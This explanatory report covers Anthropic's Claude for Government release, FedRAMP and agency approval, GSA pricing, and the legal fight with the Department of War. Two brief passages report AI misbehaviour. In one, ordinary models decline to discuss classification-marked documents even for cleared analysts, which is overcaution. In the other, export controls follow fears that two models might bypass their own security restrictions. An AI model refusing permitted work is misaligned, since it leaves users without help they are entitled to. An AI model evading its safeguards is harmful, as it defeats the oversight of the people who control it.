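# Anthropic's general release of Claude for Government

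## What was released, and how US agencies approve and buy software

The American company Anthropic offers Claude for Government, a version of its AI system Claude, to US public agencies and their contractors. The service runs in a computing environment with a FedRAMP High authorization, the strictest of the three traditional levels in the US government's security programme for unclassified cloud services. It became generally available on 30 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Press coverage followed a day later, including Hale's *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms* (2026).

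The release centres on Claude Desktop, an application in which staff can ask Claude questions, give it longer tasks to carry out on their files, or have it write and change software. Anthropic's *Claude for government* lists federal, state and local agencies as eligible, along with contractors and other organizations that support government work. Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available* announced that two additions were entering early access at the same time. These are a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that developers use by typing commands in a terminal, and Claude for Microsoft 365, which puts Claude inside Microsoft's office applications.

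At the time of the release, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Department of War (the Defense Department's name since September 2025). In March 2026 the department had designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. A federal district court ruled one designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court upheld a separate one on 25 September. Anthropic says the designation still in force applies only to work under the department's own contracts, so civilian agencies, states and cities can still use Claude.

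### Agents and release stages

A chatbot answers a question with text, and the reader decides what to do with it. An AI agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and software on the computer carries it out and returns the result. The model then picks its next action, and the loop continues until the agent finishes the task or somebody stops it. For example, an agent asked to merge two spreadsheets opens both files and writes the merged one, whereas a chatbot gives the user instructions for doing so.

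Claude Code is an agent of this kind for programmers. Defra's *Claude Code*, guidance from the British environment ministry, describes a tool that reads large bodies of code, writes fixes and runs tests, and that asks permission before it changes files or runs commands. Cowork applies the same method to office work. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) gives the examples of memos, casework, slide decks and reviews of requests for proposals. Anthropic began merging Cowork into ordinary conversation with Claude in September 2026, and the change has since reached Claude for Government.

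A chatbot's bad answer does damage only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent can overwrite files directly. An agency approving an agent therefore has to ask what it can access and change on the agency's computers, as well as where text is sent.

Anthropic released the tools in three stages. Early access opens a product to selected customers, and a public beta opens it to customers generally, for trial. General availability means that the tools are officially ready for widespread use, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). Claude Code and Cowork entered public beta in Claude for Government on 7 July 2026 and reached general availability twelve weeks later. Commercial customers got Cowork earlier. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date its first preview to 12 January and its general availability to 9 April, nearly six months before general availability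 in Claude for Government.

Anthropic chooses these labels, and they do not affect whether an agency may use the product. The July beta already ran in a FedRAMP High environment, while Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's commercial service for large customers, has been on general sale for far longer and has no FedRAMP authorization. The 30 September release therefore gave agencies no legal permission that they had lacked in July. With it, Anthropic did assure agencies that the product was finished, which may well matter to an official who must personally accept the risk of running it.

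### Rating the harm

That official's decision is called an authority to operate (ATO), a signed acceptance of the risk of running a particular system. Each federal agency issues its own ATOs.

An agency starts work on an ATO by assessing its information, and evaluates the product later. Under FIPS 199, a federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency rates the potential harm if the information leaked (a loss of confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity), and if staff could not reach it (availability). Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one, which can include loss of life. The whole system takes the highest of the three ratings, so an investigative database whose exposure would be catastrophic is rated high even if a day's outage would do little harm.

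In FIPS 199's worked examples, routine administrative information at a financial organization rates low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Sensitive details of a contract that an agency has not yet put out to bid rate moderate for confidentiality, and highly sensitive files from a law enforcement investigation rate high.

The rating determines how much protection the system needs. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, such as rules on logins, logging, backups and incident response, with a baseline set for each level. The agency then adjusts that baseline to suit its system.

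### What FedRAMP does, and what it leaves to the agency

Once the system includes a cloud service, the supplier manages many of those controls. The agency does not run the data centre and cannot easily inspect it. If every agency examined suppliers separately, each supplier would go through much the same examination dozens of times.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, exists to avoid this. It is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which also negotiates many purchases for the whole federal government. According to a 2024 memo from the White House budget office, OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, the program's main purpose is to help agencies choose and adopt cloud services with suitable safeguards. On the traditional route, a supplier first finds a federal agency to sponsor it. An independent assessor tests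 the supplier's security, and the sponsor reviews the results and issues an ATO for its own use. FedRAMP then checks that the package of evidence is complete and certifies the service. After that, every other agency can reuse the package, and the sponsor is one customer among others.

Reuse has a limit because FedRAMP "does not grant an Authorization to Operate (ATO) of any kind" and accepts no risk on an agency's behalf. This is because someone assessing a supplier can establish that the supplier encrypts stored data, but not that a particular agency has removed the accounts of former staff.

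Suppose a federal benefits office wants an agent to summarize disability claims. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* sets out the order of work:

1. The office describes the task, the users, the data and any prohibited uses, draws the boundary of its own system, and rates that system under FIPS 199.
2. It reads the FedRAMP packages of candidate services and checks which features fall inside the boundary that the assessors examined. A feature outside that boundary lacks the protection of the certification, even if it appears in the same application.
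3. It reads the supplier's configuration guide to see whether it can connect its own login system, collect the logs it needs and set its own rules for keeping data.
4. It configures the service, tests the result, trains its staff and writes all this down in a security plan.
5. The responsible official weighs the risk that remains and signs an ATO, which names the approved use, the information covered and the conditions.

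Afterwards the office has to keep monitoring its own controls and the supplier's continuing reports. If its policy allows, the office may run a short pilot before the ATO with public or similarly harmless information, but the rules on privacy, records and purchasing still apply.

The package saves work mostly in the second step. FedRAMP tells agencies to treat it as "presumptively adequate evidence" of the supplier's part, so the office can ask questions about it without redoing the assessment. The office still has to assess everything about its own use. Anthropic advertises that agencies "build on an assessed package, not from zero", which is fair. It also advertises that capabilities arrive "in weeks, not years", but gives no approval times to support this. How long an ATO takes depends largely on the agency's share of the work, and an AI agent probably adds to that share because much of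 what can go wrong with it happens on the agency's own machines.

All this binds federal agencies. States and cities set their own security rules, and some of their uses need no FedRAMP authorization.

### New names and a newer route

In 2026, FedRAMP renamed its authorizations "certifications" because people confused the old word with an agency's authorization to operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The Low, Moderate and High levels became Classes B, C and D, with a new entry-level Class A below them. The new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. Anthropic still writes "FedRAMP High authorization", which is Class D in the new terms.

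FedRAMP says a class measures how much evidence the supplier has committed to provide, and how often. The law firm describes the classes as levels of security, but FedRAMP rejects that reading, because a supplier with excellent security may choose a low class to keep its prices down. The classes also don't map one-for-one onto the FIPS 199 ratings, although FedRAMP gives a rule of thumb.

| FIPS 199 rating of the agency's system | Potential harm | Class presumed adequate for most such systems |
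|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | B, C or D |
| Moderate | Serious | C or D |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | D |

An agency may use a service in a lower class than the table lists if it adds its own protections. With such protections, some high-impact systems can use a Class C service.

The larger change is a second way to earn the certificate. The older route, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalogue and holds commercial services to much the same requirements as systems that agencies build themselves. Under Rev5, suppliers have typically had to find a sponsor and build a separate government edition of their product, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, needs no sponsor. The supplier reports on a set of Key Security Indicators, which summarize its security capabilities, and keeps the evidence current with automated checks,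 whereas Rev5 relies on FedRAMP's review of filed paperwork. A company can use 20x to certify its ordinary commercial product if that product already runs on certified infrastructure.

FedRAMP tested 20x in pilots, including one at the Moderate level that ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and gave priority to AI services. FedRAMP counted 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) declared the route widely available on 25 June 2026. Applications opened on 3 August for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

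When Claude for Government became generally available, however, 20x did not yet cover the top tier. In July, FedRAMP (2026) planned a Class D pilot for late 2026 and a formal option for early 2027. A supplier seeking a High authorization in September 2026 still had to use the older route and have a sponsoring agency. Anthropic is using 20x to seek a Moderate authorization for Claude Enterprise, which was still "in process" in late October. If that succeeds, federal staff could use much the same product as private companies do. Their agencies would still have to issue their own ATOs, because 20x changes how a supplier proves its security but does not replace the agency's decision.

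### Protected information and military grades

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as tax records and many export-controlled technical drawings. CUI also has a FIPS 199 rating, which measures the harm that a security failure would cause. Federal rules require that rating to be at least moderate for confidentiality.

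The Department of War grades cloud services on its own scale of Impact Levels, from IL2 to IL6. IL4 covers CUI, IL5 covers more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and IL6 covers information classified Secret. These are easily confused with FedRAMP's levels, because FedRAMP also used to call Low, Moderate and High "impact levels". According to *Navigating FedRAMP’s Move to Certification Classes*, an article by the compliance vendor Continuum GRC, suppliers regularly faced the question of whether FedRAMP High was interchangeable with IL5. The two are not interchangeable, and Claude for Government has the High authorization but no IL5 approval.

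### How agencies buy

An agency with an ATO still needs a contract. Negotiating one from scratch under federal purchasing rules is slow, so GSA keeps a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts called the Multiple Award Schedule. A supplier or its reseller agrees on prices and terms with GSA once, and agencies then place orders against that contract. Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* describes the Schedule's advantage as a settled price and conditions that already comply with the federal acquisition regulations.

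OneGov is a GSA programme that uses the government's combined buying power to negotiate discounts from technology companies. GSA (2025) announced its first OneGov agreement with Anthropic in August 2025, covering all three branches of government. Each company's deal has its own end date. Anthropic extended its offer by a month in September 2026, which left Google's Gemini as the only OneGov discount due to expire that month, according to Robles (2026) in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*. The current Anthropic agreement takes 40% off the price of usage, as Wilkinson (2026) reported on 27 October in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Agencies get that price by ordering through the Schedule.

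A GSA discount does not mean that a product has security approval, even though FedRAMP is part of GSA. The October agreement, for example, also covers Claude Enterprise, which federal offices cannot use for work that requires a FedRAMP High service.

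## How Claude entered government work, June 2024 to February 2026

In June 2024, Anthropic made two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, available to US agencies through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Agencies could use them in AWS GovCloud, its cloud for government customers, or through an AWS marketplace for the intelligence agencies. An agency's programmers could build Claude into their own software, but Anthropic did not yet offer agencies an application that other staff could log in to.

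Anthropic's standard rules allowed intelligence agencies few uses of its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, prohibited customers from using Claude to track people's location or communications without their consent, manage a battlefield, or identify content for a government to censor. It also prohibited most police work, but allowed back-office tasks and searches for missing persons. However, one clause let Anthropic tailor the limits in a government customer's contract to that customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate.

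Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions of this kind that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. The examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. All other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 in Anthropic's own system of precautions, which become stricter as models become more dangerous.

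An agency could ask Claude which foreign government was behind a sabotage campaign, but could not use it to design a weapon. The announcement named no agencies and quoted no contract terms, so it is hard to tell how narrow the exceptions were in practice.

### Classified networks and the Pentagon agreement

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, announced a partnership with AWS. Palantir would offer the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside its AI platform, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that the platform ran on an AWS-hosted system rated IL6, so Claude could now work on information classified up to Secret. The companies promised faster document review and analysis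 of large amounts of data. They also expected Claude to help officials in urgent situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities".

That partnership used the same models Anthropic sold to everyone. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a separate set of models built for national security customers and limited to people working in classified environments. (Claude for Government is a different product, an application for unclassified work.) An ordinary model may decline to discuss a document because it carries classification markings, even if the analyst asking has the right clearance. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says the new models refuse less often in such cases and better understand intelligence documents, important languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. Anthropic wrote that the models had passed the same safety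 testing as its others, but it gave no figures for any of the improvements.

Anthropic said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using Claude Gov. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top secret environments, one level above what the Palantir system allowed (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

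The Pentagon then became a direct customer. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced an agreement with Anthropic that allowed the department to spend up to $200 million but did not oblige it to spend that much. The office made awards with the same limit to Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). It wanted the four companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI agents carry out several steps of a task.

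Anthropic's two-year agreement covered prototypes. The company planned to work with military organizations to find where AI would help most, then build working prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on the department's data. It also planned to help the department's experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

### The first Claude for Government

Civilian offices mostly do unclassified work, which usually requires a cloud service with a FedRAMP authorization. Anthropic had no authorization of its own in early 2025, and getting one is slow. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* explains that AI companies got around this by selling through cloud providers that already had the approvals. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025) announced on 2 April that agencies could use Claude for FedRAMP High work on Google's platform for running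 AI models. Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, followed in June with approval for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*. The two models offered there, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, were about a year old or older.

Both platforms are mainly for organizations that build their own software. To reach ordinary staff, Anthropic joined FedStart, a programme that lets other companies offer their software in Palantir's already accredited environment. Business Wire's *Anthropic Joins Palantir’s FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application* announced in April 2025 that Google Cloud would host a Claude application, and that Anthropic expected to start offering it to millions of federal employees within months, for writing, analyzing data and solving problems. FedScoop noted that Anthropic had also shown interest in getting its own authorization.

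By August 2025 Anthropic was selling a FedRAMP High application called Claude for Government. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists it beside the Claude Gov models and the API on AWS and Google Cloud. This first version was a web application in which staff typed requests and read the answers.

In April 2026, Anthropic's help pages described how the application worked. Staff signed in with their agency's own login, and the agency could have accounts created and removed automatically as people joined and left. Claude could search the web and use connectors, which are links to other systems. A banner could remind users how sensitive the information on their screen was allowed to be. The application did not include Claude Code or Cowork, so Claude could not edit files or run commands on a user's computer.

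### The schedule listing and the $1 agreement

In July 2025, GSA made Claude easier for agencies to buy by adding Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government to a Multiple Award Schedule contract held by the reseller Carahsoft. Carahsoft offers products from more than 300 other companies under the same contract. GSA announced the listing on 5 August, together with those of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

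The OneGov agreement followed on 12 August. Under it, GSA offered "every eligible participating agency" up to a year of both Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government for $1, with technical support from Anthropic to get started. Executive agencies could order through the Schedule. The offer also covered Congress and the courts, but they had to approve the arrangement themselves and use their own contracts.

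Anthropic's OneGov offer cost each agency $1 in total, and adding users cost nothing more. An agency with 10,000 staff would have paid $1, whereas a per-user price would have come to $10,000. GSA's own announcement lists the term as "Access for $1 Per Agency", and the reseller's purchase sheet, Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, has "Price per organization". When Anthropic extended the offer in September 2026, though, Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, described it as "$1 per user", and Robles used the same words.

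The purchase sheet also has limits that the announcements don't mention. GSA and Anthropic both promised access to the company's "frontier models", meaning its most advanced ones. Carahsoft repeated that promise, but lower on the same page it restricted the offer to "Haiku and Sonnet base models only", which excluded Opus, Anthropic's most capable line at the time. Within the executive branch, the offer covered only civilian departments and agencies. Both the offer and the access were set to end on 10 August 2026, so an agency that signed up in February 2026 would have had about six months at that price.

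### Who was using Claude by February 2026

Neither GSA nor Anthropic said how many agencies were paying for Claude when they announced these steps, though that count would be the best measure of what the steps achieved. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* compiled public reports of where they were using it. The table adds to these reports two uses from 2025, at GSA and the District of Columbia's health department, and the military uses that Anthropic described in February 2026.

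| Organization | Reported use of Claude |
|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services | Staff could put questions to Claude securely |
| Office of Personnel Management | A pilot, listed in the agency's 2025 inventory of AI uses |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Available across the laboratory, including for research on nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Available to staff |
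| NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Helped with the laboratory's first AI-planned drive on Mars |
| GSA | One of several companies' models in GSAi, the agency's internal chatbot |
| District of Columbia Department of Health | Helped residents reach health services in several languages |
| Military and intelligence agencies | Intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations, modelling and simulation |

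Most of these entries show that staff had access to Claude but give little information about how often they used it. For example, in July 2025 Anthropic wrote that the Livermore laboratory would make Claude available to more than 10,000 people. A month later, it wrote in *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* that 10,000 scientists and researchers there "use Claude daily". Axios puts the laboratory's workforce at nearly 10,000. It is unlikely that every employee began using Claude daily within weeks, so the 10,000 is probably the number of people with access.

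The list is also poor evidence for the success of Claude for Government in particular. Axios does not identify the product each agency used, and an agency could get Claude through Amazon, Google, Palantir or Claude Enterprise instead. GSA had Claude in its own chatbot before the Schedule listing.

Anthropic described the military uses in a statement reported in AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*. Operational planning and cyber operations go beyond the foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic had permitted in June 2024, so the company had evidently widened its terms for these customers. It still refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the two uses at the centre of its dispute with the Department of War.

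Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing Semafor, reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's usage policy and that the administration was annoyed by the company's refusal to allow surveillance work.

### Why the price was so low, and the worry about dependence

GSA wanted federal staff to start using AI quickly. It later explained that agencies had wanted to try the tools before going through a lengthy acquisition. At $1, an agency could find out whether Claude was useful without first justifying a large budget item.

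GSA also wanted several suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1, Google 47 cents, and xAI 42 cents, while Meta offered its Llama models free, according to Fortune (2025). Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, told the Wall Street Journal that he liked "having strong competition and market tension" between the companies.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove cost as a barrier so that federal workers could use the same AI as private companies. It also had an apparent commercial motive, since the federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology and cybersecurity, according to The Verge's *AI companies are chasing government users with steep discounts*. The article compared the $1 offers to how software companies such as Slack sign up as many users as they can, hoping that employers will later pay much more to keep the service.

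This method works because an agency that adopts Claude must not only buy a licence but also assess the product's security, sign an ATO, train its staff and connect its own systems. If the price then rises, the agency must either pay the higher price or do much of that work again with another supplier. This is usually called vendor lock-in.

Ask Sage, a company that sells government customers access to AI models, raised lock-in as part of a formal challenge to the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements. It filed protests on 15 August 2025 with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears disputes over federal contracts. Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, pointed out in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that the deals lasted only a year and left the later years unclear. He also argued that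 the $1 price covered only the chat interface, so agencies would pay regular fees for secure access to the underlying models, and that federal rules require the government to pay market prices for commercial products.

Chaillan also objected that the products on offer were commercial versions that had not gone through FedRAMP. That was true of Claude Enterprise but not of Claude for Government, which the same $1 price also covered.

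GAO dismissed the Anthropic protest on 18 December 2025 without ruling on any of these arguments. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had created the $1 price by modifying Carahsoft's existing contract, and that GAO does not generally review such modifications. It makes an exception for changes that go beyond a contract's original scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder may invoke it. Ask Sage sold its own products through Carahsoft, which made it a supplier rather than a bidder. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports that after the ruling Chaillan complained of "exploitative loopholes" and predicted that the deals would waste billions of dollars.

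Ask Sage had an obvious interest in the outcome, since few customers would pay it for what they could get elsewhere for a dollar. But its question about later prices was fair, because the August 2025 announcement gave no price for a second year. As OneGov neared its first anniversary in spring 2026, FedScoop heard praise from government technology leaders, but also confusion about how the programme worked and whether it would last. ProPublica warned of hidden costs based on the government's earlier technology purchases, according to Political Bytes' *The federal government is rushing toward AI* (2026).

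The competition that GSA arranged partly addressed this problem, since an agency unhappy with Anthropic's next price could threaten to move to OpenAI or Google, although it would have to pay for the move. But the rivals' prices were introductory too, so in 2025 an agency could not tell what any of the alternatives would cost once it depended on them. The $1 price for Claude ended in October 2026. Months earlier, Trump's February order had forced agencies to unwind projects built on Claude whatever the cost, exposing a form of dependence that the pricing debate had largely overlooked.

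## The order to stop using Claude and the court rulings, February to September 2026

The dispute behind Trump's order began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which the company also calls fully autonomous weapons.

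Both limits had been in the department's terms from the start. With those terms in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the 2025 prototype agreement. The limits existed only as written terms, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems and cannot see what staff there ask Claude to do.

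On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. After that, Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general rule.

### The case for each side

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gave a separate reason for each limit. On weapons, the company argued that today's models are not reliable enough and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. On surveillance, it argued that mass monitoring of Americans violates fundamental rights. It added that, as far as it knew, neither limit had affected a government mission.

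Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a more specific argument in emails to the department, writing that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Officials may lawfully hold many scattered records about people, but they used to lack the staff to read and combine them all. An AI system can do that work, so a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it once did. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable.

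The Pentagon's best argument was that Congress, the courts and elected officials already limit what US forces may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits gains a say in military operations that no voter gave it. A commander also cannot rely on a tool if its maker may object to a lawful use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

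Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a similar case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves the military unsure what it can count on.

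Amodei denied wanting any such control, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that the limits concern only "high-level usage areas". But someone has to decide whether a particular use falls inside one of those areas. For example, a weapon that chooses among targets an officer has already approved may or may not count as fully autonomous. The department did not want Anthropic to make the final decision in such cases.

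NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have had little practical effect, and the Pentagon's real concern was probably the precedent. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

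Neither side disputed that the department could simply stop buying Claude. The lawsuits were about everything else the government did.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to the military and essential to it.

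Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with it.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this meant that a firm selling boots to the army could not use Claude for its payroll. Anthropic said the same day that Hegseth had no legal power to impose a ban that broad, and that it would challenge any designation in court.

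On 27 February, GSA removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule and from USAi.gov, a free platform where federal agencies try out AI models. States and cities can also buy from the Schedule, so they could no longer buy from Anthropic that way, even though Trump's directive did not cover them.

Other agencies followed within days. State Department officials told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic, citing the President's order. The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable its enterprise version of Claude and asked staff to identify what depended on it and what could replace it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 2 March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and they were gone from its systems by the end of the week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude.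 The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude for Government on 3 March.

The effects also spread to companies. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that agency has nothing to do with defence. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

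### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. He relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written on 2 March. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He gave four reasons why the risk had grown:

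- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It had asked for what he called an approval role in operational decisions.
- It had become "increasingly hostile" in the press during the negotiations.
- Its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The last was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

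Negotiations continued after the determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

Hegseth's determination rested on two laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, out of concern that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. He can do this only to address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. He must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell congressional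 committees which ones he considered.

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the relevant part is 41 U.S.C. 4713. Its definition of a supply chain risk is similar to the older law's, but it includes extracting data and ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". That wording later became central to the case.

Challenges under the two laws also went to different courts. Under the 2018 Act, an excluded company has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Only that court may hear such a challenge. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, petitioning the D.C. Circuit over the 2018 Act and suing in a federal trial court in California over the 2010 law, Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban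 on contractors.

### Opposite early results

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive or keeping in place any instruction based on it. It also blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. Lin did not require the Department of War to use Claude and left it free to move to other suppliers by lawful means.

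Lin reasoned that if the department feared for its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

GSA said on 3 April that it was withdrawing its February announcement and restoring the previous arrangements. It said it would offer Anthropic's models in its own chat tool, in services for other agencies and on the Schedule. The government appealed Lin's injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency pause. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, later put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

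On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. In their order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran). They acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk under the Act, and scheduled an expedited hearing to settle them. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche nevertheless called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

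From April, then, civilian agencies could use Claude again while the Pentagon's exclusion remained in place.

The government was also working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed possible collaboration, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, was deploying the model. In June the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on the grounds that they might bypass their own security restrictions. Anthropic and the administration agreed on safeguards a few weeks later, and the administration lifted the controls, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). This dispute was separate from the one over the two refused uses.

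### The California ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She did so by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

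On the first point, Lin held that Anthropic had been speaking about the proper limits on military AI, a matter of public concern, even though it was also negotiating a contract. The government did not contest the second point. She relied largely on the government's own words as evidence of the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memo that the company's conduct in the press was one reason the risk had grown.

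The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. This argument has some merit, because on 24 February Hegseth tied his threat to the contract terms and did not ask Anthropic to stop talking to reporters. Lin answered that the department had worked under the two limits for two years without calling Anthropic a risk, and that nobody had mentioned a designation until the disagreement reached the press. She also cited an admission in the government's filings that, whatever the contract said, the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models. Lin concluded that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have protected the company from the designation.

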